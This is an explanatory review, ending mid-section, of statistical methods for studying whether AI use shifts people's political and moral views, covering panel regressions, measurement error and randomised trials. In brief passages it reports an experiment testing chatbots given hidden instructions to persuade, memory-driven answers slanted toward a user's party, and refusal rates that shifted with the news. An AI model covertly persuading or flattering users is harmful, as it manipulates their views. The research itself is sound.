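Until recently, most researchers handled gradual adoption with a single regression that includes a constant for each person, a constant for each year and one number for the effect. This works if the effect is the same for everyone and at every stage of use, but otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong. In the next example, AI moves people by 0.03 SD in their first year of use and 0.09 in their second, and nothing else changes their views.

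| Average view | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, starts in 2026 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Late group, starts in 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The regression averages two comparisons. Between 2025 and 2026, the early group moves 0.03 further than the late group, which is the correct effect. Between 2026 and 2027, the regression uses the early group as the comparison for the late group, even though the early group already uses AI. The late group moves by 0.03 and the early group by 0.06, so the difference is −0.03. The two differences average to zero, although AI has moved everyone.

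Borusyak and colleagues call the later comparison "forbidden". It is a particular problem for research on long-term use because growth in the effect lowers the estimate. When the effect fades, the regression overstates it instead. If AI moved people's views by 0.09 SD in the first year and the effect faded to 0.03 SD by the second, the regression would give 0.12 SD, more than the effect in either year.

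Their remedy is to estimate the constants for people and years using only observations of people who are not yet using AI. The researcher then predicts what each user's view would have been without AI, subtracts the prediction from the user's actual answer and averages the differences. In the example, the late group's views did not change between 2025 and 2026, so the early group's predicted view for 2026 is 0 and the estimated effect is 0.03. By 2027 everyone in the example uses AI, so the method gives no estimate for that year.

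The choice of method can greatly affect the estimate. When Borusyak and colleagues reanalysed how US households spent their tax rebates, they estimated that households spent 8–11% of the money on the goods studied within three months, about half of what earlier research had found. Most of that spending came in the first month, and the older method had exaggerated the total because the effect faded quickly. Other recent methods also avoid forbidden comparisons, but their margins of error here were roughly 1.5 to 3.5 times as wide.

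### Checking the years before adoption

All of these methods assume parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the views of future users and non-users were already moving apart before the users adopted AI. This requires at least two panel waves before adoption, which is already difficult to arrange for most younger adults.

The check often misses a drift large enough to matter. Suppose future users would drift 0.05 SD further left than non-users over two years without AI, as in the invented example at the start. A researcher follows 1,000 people in each group, and their answers two years apart have a correlation of 0.7, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. The standard error of the difference between the groups' changes is then about 0.035 SD. A conventional test has about a 30% chance of detecting the drift, even though the drift is larger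 than the AI effect of 0.03 SD. For an 80% chance, she would need around 3,800 people in each group. If she goes ahead only when the test finds nothing, she will tend to keep samples in which the drift was hidden by chance.

Graphs of the years around adoption can also mislead. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, simulated data in which the treatment had no effect but the treated group drifted steadily away from the comparison group. The conventional graph showed a straight line, but the default graphs from two newer methods were flat before treatment and then climbed, as if the treatment had an effect. The next table shows why, using a drift of 0.02 SD per wave and no AI effect.

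| Wave | Conventional graph | Default graph from two newer methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the last non-AI wave | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| One before the last non-AI wave | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Last wave without AI | 0 | 0.02 |
| First wave with AI | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Second wave with AI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Third wave with AI | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For waves before adoption, the newer methods show the change in views since the previous wave. For waves after adoption, they show the total change since the last wave before it. A steady drift in views therefore looks like an effect that starts with adoption. The method of Borusyak and colleagues has a different asymmetry, which produced a sudden drop in Roth's simulation. Roth recommends measuring every wave against the last one before adoption, where the software allows it, or putting the earlier trends on a separate graph.

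Rambachan and Roth (2023) developed a way to test how far from parallel the trends of users and non-users would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose that, before adoption, the gap between future users and non-users changed by at most 0.02 SD from one wave to the next, and that the estimated effect after one wave of AI use is 0.05 SD. If the gap would have changed by no more than 0.02 SD after adoption without AI, the true effect lies between 0.03 and 0.07 SD. If it could have changed by twice as much, the range is 0.01 to 0.09 SD. The range reaches zero if the gap could have changed by two and a half times as much as it ever did before adoption, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

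The ranges also have to allow for chance error, and they widen as a study goes on. A drift of up to 0.02 per wave could reach 0.06 over three waves, so an estimate of 0.05 would be compatible with no effect. If users had been drifting steadily in one direction, the researcher could instead assume that the drift continued at about the same rate. For example, if it had been 0.02 per wave and could speed up or slow down by 0.01, an estimate of 0.05 after one wave would imply an effect between 0.02 and 0.04.

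### Cross-lagged models

Psychologists and communication researchers often analyse panels in another way. A cross-lagged model uses each wave to predict the next, in both directions:

views now = (a × earlier views) + (b × earlier AI use)

AI use now = (c × earlier AI use) + (d × earlier views)

If b differs from zero, people who used more AI went on to hold different views from others who had started with the same views. If d differs from zero, people's views predict how much AI they later use, which is a form of selection. *Disentangling the Longitudinal Relationship Between Social Media Use, Political Expression* (2026) describes the model as "common and widely advocated" in research on social media and political participation.

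The basic model can find an effect where there is none, because one survey answer is an imperfect measure of a person's usual view. Suppose AI has no effect, but open-minded people use it more and also lean left. Views at two waves correlate at 0.7, and AI use correlates at 0.2 with views at each wave. The model will then estimate that people whose AI use is one standard deviation (SD) higher move 0.06 SD further left. The earlier survey answer captures only part of the lasting differences between people, and the model attributes some of the rest to AI.

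The random-intercept version gives each person her own long-run average and tests whether, after using AI more than she usually does, she holds views that differ from her usual ones. Open-mindedness no longer distorts the result if both it and its influence stay constant. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* applied this version to four waves of a survey of 1,294 people around the 2022 French election. It found that trust in news sources led to more use of them, and that the media also had an effect. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* followed 1,923 older Dutch adults over about ten years. More social internet use predicted slightly less loneliness later (a standardised effect of −0.07), while loneliness did not predict later internet use.

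Neither version controls for causes that change over time. If an election campaign prompts someone to ask a chatbot about the candidates and also shifts her views over the following months, the shift can appear in both models as an effect of the chatbot. The random-intercept version is also weak for studying long-term use. Someone who used an assistant every day before and throughout the study has no unusual periods of use to analyse, and any lasting change that AI has already caused is part of her long-run average.

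### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

The closest thing to a long panel study of how chatbots influence people is about loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents reported social use.

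Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who had increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months later. But when they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. On both measures, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more.

Dunn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is harder to shift because it is a more stable trait. This is a reasonable explanation, but the result could also come from how the outcomes were measured. A single question picks up more passing moods than a broad scale, and a bad few months could make a person feel isolated and turn to a chatbot without the chatbot making anything worse. The researchers asked about some possible causes, including breakups,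 relocations and new relationships. Breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

Results can also depend on how a study measures AI use. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used a cross-lagged model with three waves and asked students how much support they felt they got from chatbots. Students who reported more support were less lonely at the next wave. But more support also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The study describes these as predictive associations, not causal effects. Feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using one often, so these results do not directly contradict the finding on isolation.

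Whether a study finds a change in political views could easily depend on which measure it reports. AI users might describe themselves as more liberal on a single question while their average position on 20 policy issues stayed the same. A researcher who looked at both and published only one could report either an effect or no effect, so she should choose her main outcome before seeing the data.

### How much adults' views change without AI

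*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tests two accounts of how adults' views change. Under active updating, a new experience changes a person's view, and the new view lasts until something else changes it. Under settled dispositions, a person has a usual view, and events move her away from it only temporarily. If someone answers 2 on a five-point scale in 2006 and 4 in 2008, active updating predicts another 4 in 2010, while a settled disposition predicts a return to around 3. Researchers therefore need a third survey wave to tell the two accounts apart.

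Kiley and Vaisey applied this idea to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that the General Social Survey put to the same people several times between 2006 and 2014. The results varied, but overall they fitted settled dispositions better. Most of the apparent change was temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour and views on high-profile issues. People were also more likely to permanently change their party than their general ideology. If AI does have lasting effects on political views, researchers may be more likely to find them in young adults' party loyalties than in older adults' self-described ideology.

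Short panels may underestimate lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that longer-running panels have found changes after major life transitions. It uses six such panels to develop a model in which early experiences have lasting effects but adults can still change. The analysis of 609 questions found that change within individuals is common but generally small.

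Political attitudes were very stable in the Michigan Youth-Parent Socialization Panel, which followed Americans from their last year of high school in 1965 into middle age. When people did change, liberals were more likely to become conservative than the reverse. *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider*, which uses General Social Survey samples from 1974 to 2018, finds that average ideology becomes more conservative with age. It scores liberals as −1, moderates as 0 and conservatives as +1, so the average rises by 0.10 if one person in ten moves one step to the right and everyone else stays put. A visible trend in the average is therefore compatible with stable views in most people. The survey samples cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of events, and the Michigan panel follows mainly one generation.

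Stable views make an AI effect easier to detect, because there is less other change to obscure it. But temporary changes in people's answers can mislead researchers studying extremity. People who give an extreme answer at one wave often do so partly by chance, and their next answer tends to be closer to the middle, an effect called regression to the mean. If a researcher sorts people into liberals and conservatives by their answers at the first wave, both groups will seem to moderate by the second, even if nothing in between changed their views.

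### Panels that link AI use to political or moral views

As of December 2026, no published survey panel appears to have estimated how ordinary AI use affects political or moral views. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues tested hidden instructions to persuade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) studied short conversations, although it recorded how many months participants had been using generative AI.

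The data for a first attempt already exist. The Gallup Workforce Panel recorded both AI use at work and party affiliation for 17,369 people in 2024 and 2025, and about 70% of them answered at least twice. Bloom and Makridis used the panel to study whether party predicts AI use. Testing whether AI use changes party would require processing the data differently, because Bloom and Makridis counted each Independent as a member of the party that person had most recently named. A Republican who became an Independent after a year of using AI would still appear as a Republican.

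The nearest published study follows Reddit accounts. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), the forum analysis that Metaxa and Engler cite, examined 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users. The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. The researchers conclude that the release made liberal users more liberal and conservative users more conservative, by enough to push a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

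Their published coefficients suggest a different explanation. The table shows each group's average score relative to autumn 2021, calculated from those coefficients. Positive numbers mean more conservative.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
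| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

After ChatGPT's release, liberal authors moved left by just 0.0001 and conservative authors by 0.0003. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the middle. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues classified authors by their comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the first period in the table but none of the others. Some authors counted as liberal only because of what they happened to write that autumn, and they looked less liberal once the classification period ended.

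The estimated effect was about four times as large among people who rarely commented. Wang and colleagues attribute this to greater use of ChatGPT, since these people's comments became longer and more like AI-written text. But an average based on a few comments is also more affected by chance, so regression to the mean would be stronger for them too. Wang and colleagues tested false release dates and found no sign of earlier polarisation. Those tests do not rule out regression to the mean, because it would make groups look less polarised over time.

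The finding that hostility fell does not have this problem, because the study did not classify authors by hostility and the fall occurred in the winter after ChatGPT's release. However, other events could have caused it, including the end of the midterm campaign. The study also has no record of who used ChatGPT and relies on software to estimate which comments ChatGPT wrote. If people posted AI-written replies, the forum's language could have changed without anyone changing their mind.

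## Measuring AI use and political and moral views

To estimate the effect of AI use on political and moral views, a researcher has to know how much each person has used AI, what answers they received and what they believe.

Mistakes about who uses AI usually make an effect look smaller. If 90% of the people recorded as users really use AI, but so do 20% of those recorded as non-users, the groups' actual use differs by only 70 percentage points. An AI effect of 0.03 SD then looks like 0.021 SD. Mistakes can also create a false effect if they are related to people's views. Someone who has come to distrust large companies may underreport how often she uses their products, and the researcher would then find distrust rising among people recorded as non-users.

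### Four ways of recording AI use

| Measure | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Every product and device | Use that people forget, don't notice or won't admit |
| Company usage logs | Exact counts and topics of conversations | Users' views, and their use of other companies' products |
| Donated conversations | Full text, often back to the first conversation | People who won't donate, and conversations they deleted or held while logged out |
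| Browser records | Visits to all websites, including search engines | Phone apps, work computers and usually the conversations themselves |

People are poor judges of their own AI use. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 Americans to rank the ways they used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions, then compared the rankings with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. Participants overestimated how often they asked for help thinking a question through, and underestimated how often they asked the assistant to judge or decide. Some may have understood the categories differently from the software that classified their messages. But people also misjudge whether they will use AI for a simple task. In an experiment described in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", although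 almost nobody had said they would.

Embarrassment may not be the main reason people underreport their AI use. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. When asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. A method that concealed individual answers gave 14%, not a statistically significant difference. But the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users showed that 68% had used it to help with a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if those 408 were typical, at least 43% of all the workers had used AI on a study. Many of those who didn't report it had probably forgotten, or didn't think a quick question counted.

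Each company's logs cover only its own products, and sometimes not all of those. OpenAI's published usage data excludes business accounts and its coding tool, Codex. About three-quarters of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues also used another AI service more than once a month.

Researchers can link donated conversations to a person's survey answers and use the date of the first conversation to work out how long ago the person started using AI. The histories that Cheng and colleagues collected go back to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release. People in Europe have a legal right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the histories of 300 users.

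The weakness of donated data is that people who donate may differ from people who don't. Cheng and colleagues found 139 people eligible for their donation study, and 52 completed it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that users of the chatbot service Character.AI who donated their logs were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The study corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can miss reasons for donating that nobody measured. A researcher running a panel should therefore also survey the people who refuse to donate and check whether their views change differently.

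Browser records cover more people but show less of what they do. A Northeastern University study of 4,608 Americans estimated that AI tools take up 2.9% of time online, but it covered only personal browsing on desktop computers, according to PPC Land's *Gmail alone beats 300,000 sites*. The share was 5.1% among adults under 30 and 1.1% among those 65 and over. However, the younger group spent 1.79 hours a day on these computers and the older group 3.22, so their AI use came to roughly 5.5 and 2 minutes a day, respectively. The younger group's share was nearly five times as large, but its time in minutes was only about two and a half times as long. Including phones, which the study did not cover, would probably widen the gap in minutes. Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, describes another browsing study, which found only a moderate correlation between people's estimates of their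 AI use and their actual visits. That study could not determine whether a visitor to ChatGPT was writing an essay or just curious.

### AI inside other products

For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025), Pew Research Center bought the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. Only 13% visited the website of a chatbot or similar tool, but 58% made at least one search that produced an AI summary. So at least half of the people who didn't visit an AI site were still shown an AI summary.

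AI use in office software is harder to measure, because a browser record can show that someone opened a document in Google Docs but not whether a built-in assistant drafted part of it. Some exposure leaves no trace in a person's records. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes language models as a primary tool for fact-checking and moderating posts on social media, so AI helps determine what people read there whether or not they use a chatbot.

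A researcher can ask separately about search summaries, built-in assistants and chatbots. She can then run the analysis twice, counting people who see only search summaries first as non-users and then as users. If the two estimates differ a lot, the result depends on what she counts as AI use.

### Why hours of use are a poor dose

A programmer who uses an assistant for 20 hours a week and spends 0.5% of that time on politics has six minutes of political conversation a week. A retiree who uses one for an hour a week and spends 30% of it asking about ballot measures has 18 minutes. Ranking the two by total hours would put the programmer first, even though the retiree talks about politics three times as much. If many people are like them, an effect of political conversations will barely show up in a comparison of heavy and light users.

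*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly available conversations. In these political conversations, people wanted information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they stated opinions. The definition of political content was broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency, and the share varied several-fold between platforms. People had agreed to release the conversations or had shared them themselves, so the 3.9% is not an estimate for all users.

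For moral views, the conversations to count are mostly personal. Cheng and colleagues include "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" among their examples. Among their 52 participants, the odds that a personal question was a request for the assistant to judge, decide or write something for the user, rather than help them do it themselves, rose by 40% a year. The number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year. At that rate, someone who had used an assistant for five years would have sent more than half of their messages in the fifth year, so time since adoption is also a poor measure of dose.

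A better measure than total use is the number of conversations a person has with AI about the topic being studied, and whether they asked for facts or for a judgement. Total use is still worth recording because it could affect views in other ways, for instance if it replaces reading a newspaper.

Counting political conversations reintroduces selection bias, though, because people ask about politics when something has already caught their attention. Zu studied the days around the Associated Press's announcement that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election. The announcement did not substantially increase how often Americans talked to AI about politics, but their political conversations became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme. Conversations in other countries showed no similar change. Frequent short surveys would help researchers tell whether views changed before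 or after the conversations.

### Keeping a record of the answers

Two people who each have ten conversations about abortion may get quite different answers, and nobody can reconstruct those answers later unless someone saved them. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to monitor assistants continuously by asking many models the same questions every day or week. They argue that occasional tests are not enough because models change without notice, answers often disappear when the user closes the page, the same model behaves differently in different products, and memory features adapt answers to the user.

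Metaxa and Engler's system for tracking refusals, AI Watchman, covers 421 topics, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). In August 2025, during attacks on Gaza, its data indicated that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was refusing more questions related to Israel. A month later, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose briefly while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication. Metaxa and Engler say that such records can't prove what caused a change. The records are also expensive to keep because each question has to be asked many times. If a researcher asks only once, a model that refuses a question 20% of the time will appear to refuse it always or never. Metaxa and Engler found that they needed 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result.

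Without a dated record of an assistant's answers, researchers running a panel study can miss an effect. Suppose the answers on immigration lean left in 2027 and move users 0.03 SD that way, then lean right in 2028 and move them back. A comparison of users' views in 2026 and 2028 would show no change, but a researcher with the record would know to look at 2027. She could also rule out some false effects, since a change in the answers cannot explain a shift in views that began before it.

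Monitoring systems usually query models through a programming interface, so they don't capture how memory affects answers in a real account. To measure this effect, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. Participants installed a browser extension that put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, asking each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off (CITP, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing whether memory was on.

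ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so CITP used the difference between two answers without memory as a baseline. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 SD larger than this baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. The slant was subtle and seemed to come from what ChatGPT emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

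CITP calls these results preliminary. In an earlier version, quoted by Tameez (2026) in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The later version reports no substantial difference in sources. The audit may understate personalisation, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

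These are standard deviations of answers, not of people's views, and the audit did not test whether the answers persuaded anyone. But the slant is another reason to measure changes among Democrats and Republicans separately, because opposite shifts could cancel out in the average.

### Random error and regression to the mean

Someone asked about higher taxes twice in a month may answer 4 the first time and 5 the second without having changed her mind. She may have read the question differently or been in a different mood. These errors mostly cancel out in the average of a large group, where their main effect is to widen the margin of error. They cause bigger problems when a researcher sorts people by their answers, because of regression to the mean.

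In a hypothetical survey, 900 people rate their view on a seven-point scale. Their usual views are 3, 4 or 5, with 300 people at each, and nobody's usual view changes. Each time they answer, a third of each group give their usual view, a third answer one point lower and a third answer one point higher. A researcher calls anyone who first answers 2 or 3 an opponent, and anyone who first answers 5 or 6 a supporter.

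| Group, by first answer | People | Average at wave 1 | Average at wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents (2 or 3) | 300 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Middle (4) | 300 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Supporters (5 or 6) | 300 | 5.33 | 4.67 |

A third of the supporters usually hold a view of 4 but happened to answer 5. At the next wave, their errors average out to zero, so both sides seem to have moderated by 0.67 points, or 0.58 SD. That is 19 times the AI effect of 0.03 SD in the earlier example. If the 900 were all AI users, the researcher might conclude that balanced answers from chatbots had made their views more moderate. She would not notice if AI had actually pushed the two sides apart by 0.03 SD each.

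Comparing users with non-users removes the problem only if both groups answer equally consistently, and people who follow politics closely probably answer more consistently than others. A safer check is to sort people by their answers at wave 1 and measure the change between waves 2 and 3. In the example, the supporters average 4.67 in both of those later waves.

### Scales and moral dilemmas

Half of the variation in those answers is random, so the question has a reliability of 0.5. Reliability is the share of variation that reflects real differences between people. Averaging several questions on the same subject raises it:

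reliability of k questions = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one question. With r = 0.5, five questions together have a reliability of 0.83, and ten have 0.91. The formula assumes that the questions measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are unrelated.

Reliability also affects any result expressed in standard deviations (SD). Random error makes answers more spread out, so the same real shift looks smaller on a less reliable measure. In the example, a shift of 0.1 points is 0.087 SD on the single question and 0.117 SD on a ten-question scale. Readers who compare two studies should check how reliable each measure is before deciding that one found a larger effect.

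However, a long scale can hide a narrow effect. If AI use shifts people's views on rent control by 0.20 points and changes no other views, their average on a ten-question scale of economic views moves by 0.02. Results for single questions are therefore worth publishing alongside the scale, with the main outcome chosen in advance.

Researchers often measure moral views with a battery of dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. A single dilemma is hard to interpret because a person might refuse because killing breaks a rule, because she doubts it would work, or because she prefers not to act at all. A good battery varies these things separately. For example, its dilemmas differ in how many lives acting would save and in whether the rule forbids or requires acting. The pattern of answers then shows which consideration has changed.

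AI users may also have discussed famous dilemmas with an assistant and remember the standard arguments. Their answers to those dilemmas could then change while their judgement of real situations stayed the same. The researcher can check for this by adding unfamiliar dilemmas, including some about families and workplaces, which are closer to what people ask assistants. Since new dilemmas may be harder or easier than old ones, she should randomly assign people to versions at each wave.

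### Questions that change their meaning

People may come to understand a question differently even when its wording stays the same. A person who calls herself "moderate" in 2026 and "liberal" in 2028 may have changed her views, or she may have learned from an assistant how political scientists use the words. If users learn this and non-users don't, it will look as if AI changed users' views. Understanding can also differ by age. "Surveillance" might suggest wiretaps to a 70-year-old and phone tracking to a 20-year-old, which could distort a comparison of young users with older non-users.

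Researchers can check whether people's views have changed or only their use of the scale by asking everyone to place the same fictional people on it. Suppose Anna is described as wanting slightly higher taxes on the rich and no other changes. If users move both themselves and Anna one point to the left, they are using the scale differently. If they move only themselves, their views have probably changed. Scales with several questions allow another test. People with the same overall position should give the same average answer to each question, regardless of their age, the year or their use of AI. If users' answers to only one question shift, either its meaning has changed or AI has affected their views on that issue alone, and the researcher will have to ask people how they understood the question.

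Changes in wording cause similar problems, including in questions about AI use. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of US adults who said they had ever used ChatGPT rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. But the earlier surveys asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT, and the 2026 question also covered other chatbots, so the change in the question could explain some of the rise. Giving the old version to a random half of the sample would have shown how much.

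### When the survey changes the answers

Repeated questioning can change people, which researchers call panel conditioning. Someone asked about rent control every six months may start reading about it. If AI users ask a chatbot about it and non-users don't look it up, the survey will have created an AI effect that would not exist outside it. If both groups start reading the same newspapers, the survey could make them more alike and hide an effect. The best check is to randomly assign some panel members to fewer waves and see whether their final answers differ from everyone else's.

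Measuring AI use may also change it. Cheng and colleagues showed participants a report on their own AI use, and 19 of the 52 then said they intended to ask AI for judgements or decisions less often. The study did not measure whether they did. A researcher who wants to observe ordinary use should withhold such reports until the panel is over.

Panels also lose people. Of the 1,254 people who answered a pilot survey in November 2023, Pew Research Center could use the browsing records of 900 in March 2025. The other 28% had left the panels, refused consent or been inactive that month. Dropout can look like an AI effect when it depends on how people's views are changing. For example, if half of the users move 0.30 SD left and half move 0.30 SD right, the true average change is zero. But if 80% of those who moved left stay in the panel and only 70% of those who moved right do, the remaining users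 appear to have moved 0.02 SD left on average. If the percentages were reversed, dropout would hide most of a real leftward effect of 0.03 SD.

When people drop out of a study, researchers usually give more weight to the remaining participants who resemble them, but this corrects only for characteristics the researchers have measured. If dropouts' views were already changing differently from those of the people who stayed, that is a useful warning sign. Paying a random sample of dropouts well for one last interview is a more convincing check.

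Participants may also guess what the researcher wants. Someone who knows that a study is about whether AI changes political views might exaggerate a change to be helpful. She might also insist that her views have not changed, which would hide an effect. It helps to ask about politics before asking about AI, or in what looks like a separate survey. To test whether guessing is a problem, the researcher can describe the study's purpose differently to two random halves of the sample and see whether their answers differ.

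Finally, some participants may use a chatbot to answer the survey. Sehgal and colleagues matched ChatGPT histories to 712,930 Prolific submissions and found AI help in 1% of them. In about 55% of the assisted submissions, AI supplied content for attitudes, preferences or other personal answers. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and the odds of assistance roughly doubled with each additional standard deviation of daily ChatGPT use.

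Chatbot-written answers could look very much like an effect of AI use, because the heaviest users are the most likely to submit a chatbot's opinions as their own. If chatbots wrote 2% of heavy users' answers and 0.5% of light users', and those answers were 1 SD to the left of the users' own views, the gap between the groups would grow by 0.015 SD. This is half the AI effect in the example, and it would appear even if nobody changed their mind. If the chatbots' answers went against the direction in which AI was moving people, they would hide part of the effect instead.

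Software that detects AI-written text will not catch all of this. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not screen. Interviewing a random subset of the panel in person would show whether heavy users give different answers when they can't consult a chatbot. If panel members have donated their conversations, the researcher can also search those conversations for her survey questions.

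## Assigning AI use at random

People who choose to use AI may differ from others in ways a researcher never thought to record, even if she measures AI use and political views well. She can avoid this problem by choosing at random who uses AI, as in the invented example at the start.

Random assignment avoids the age-period-cohort problem because the researcher can measure the effect of AI use without knowing how much of the change in views came from ageing and how much from, say, a recession. Both groups contain people of the same ages, born in the same years, who live through the same news. Ageing, events and generation therefore add the same amount to each group's average, and subtracting one average from the other removes it. Time since adoption is no longer a problem either, because as long as the control group stays off AI, it shows how views would have changed without AI by any given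 date.

Random assignment still leaves chance differences between groups. The average views of two random groups of 1,000 people each typically differ by about 0.045 SD before the experiment starts, which is more than the AI effect of 0.03 SD in the example. Researchers reduce this error by measuring views beforehand and adjusting for them, or by grouping similar people before randomizing. Velez and colleagues sorted participants into blocks of 20 people with similar earlier views, trust in the assistant and habits of use, then randomized within each block.

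Events can also change how AI affects people, and subtracting one group's results from the other's does not remove that change. A trial run during an election campaign measures AI's effect during a campaign, when people ask AI more political questions and hear more arguments from other sources.

### What to randomise

A researcher can give AI to people who don't use it, pay users to stop, alter the assistant they use, or withhold one feature. Each design estimates a different effect.

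| Design | Effect it estimates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Giving access | Starting to use AI, for people who had not yet started | Effects on established users |
| Paying people to stop | A temporary break, for users who accept the payment | Lasting changes that AI has already made |
| Altering the assistant | One version compared with another | Anything both versions do |
| Withholding a feature | One feature, for people who keep the rest | Effects of the other features |

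Randomly giving people access to AI comes closest to testing the question most people have in mind, but the pool of possible participants is shrinking. *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao, 2024) is a registered trial in Latin America with a planned 12,000 participants. It divides them into 20 groups, gives the groups different AI tools and news reports, and tracks their political attitudes for several weeks. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026, and its registration lists no results. Because the groups receive news reports as well as tools, isolating a tool's effect requires comparing groups that received the same report.

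Paying people to stop using AI suits a population where AI use is already common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A random half had to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

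The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an assistant. In a political version of this trial, a person who asks her brother about a ballot measure instead of asking ChatGPT may change her view because of what he says.

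Zhao and colleagues report no political outcomes, although their design would have allowed them to study ordinary AI use. A break from AI also doesn't necessarily undo the effects of adopting it. If three years with an assistant have permanently moved someone's views by 0.10 SD, two weeks without it will show no effect. The drop in loneliness was larger among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but was unrelated to how much time they spent on it each day. This could mean that years of use matter more than hours per day. However, Zhao and colleagues did not randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ from later ones.

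The trial also shows how drop-out can weaken a randomised comparison. At the end of the break, 86% of the two-week group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. People in the two-week group could collect an $80 bonus for keeping off AI, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. In the worst case, where the additional people who stayed all came from one extreme of the scale, the two-week group's average in that survey would have been off by about 0.25 SD. Two statistical corrections for drop-out gave results similar to the main ones, but both assume that the researchers measured whatever made people leave.

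Withholding a feature asks less of participants. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI summaries from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Most participants did not work out what was being tested, and the group without summaries was as satisfied with its searches as the control group. On searches that would normally show a summary, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when it was removed and 0.38 when it was shown. The summaries therefore cut clicks by 38% (39.8% in a June revision, according to PPC Land).

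The experiment shows that researchers can change what people read without asking them to give anything up, but it did not measure their views. A longer version with a survey could test whether visiting fewer websites changes people's politics. Agarwal and Sen also tried to make a third group use more AI by redirecting their searches to Google's conversational AI Mode, but many participants dropped out or installed other extensions to get around it.

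### When people don't follow their assignment

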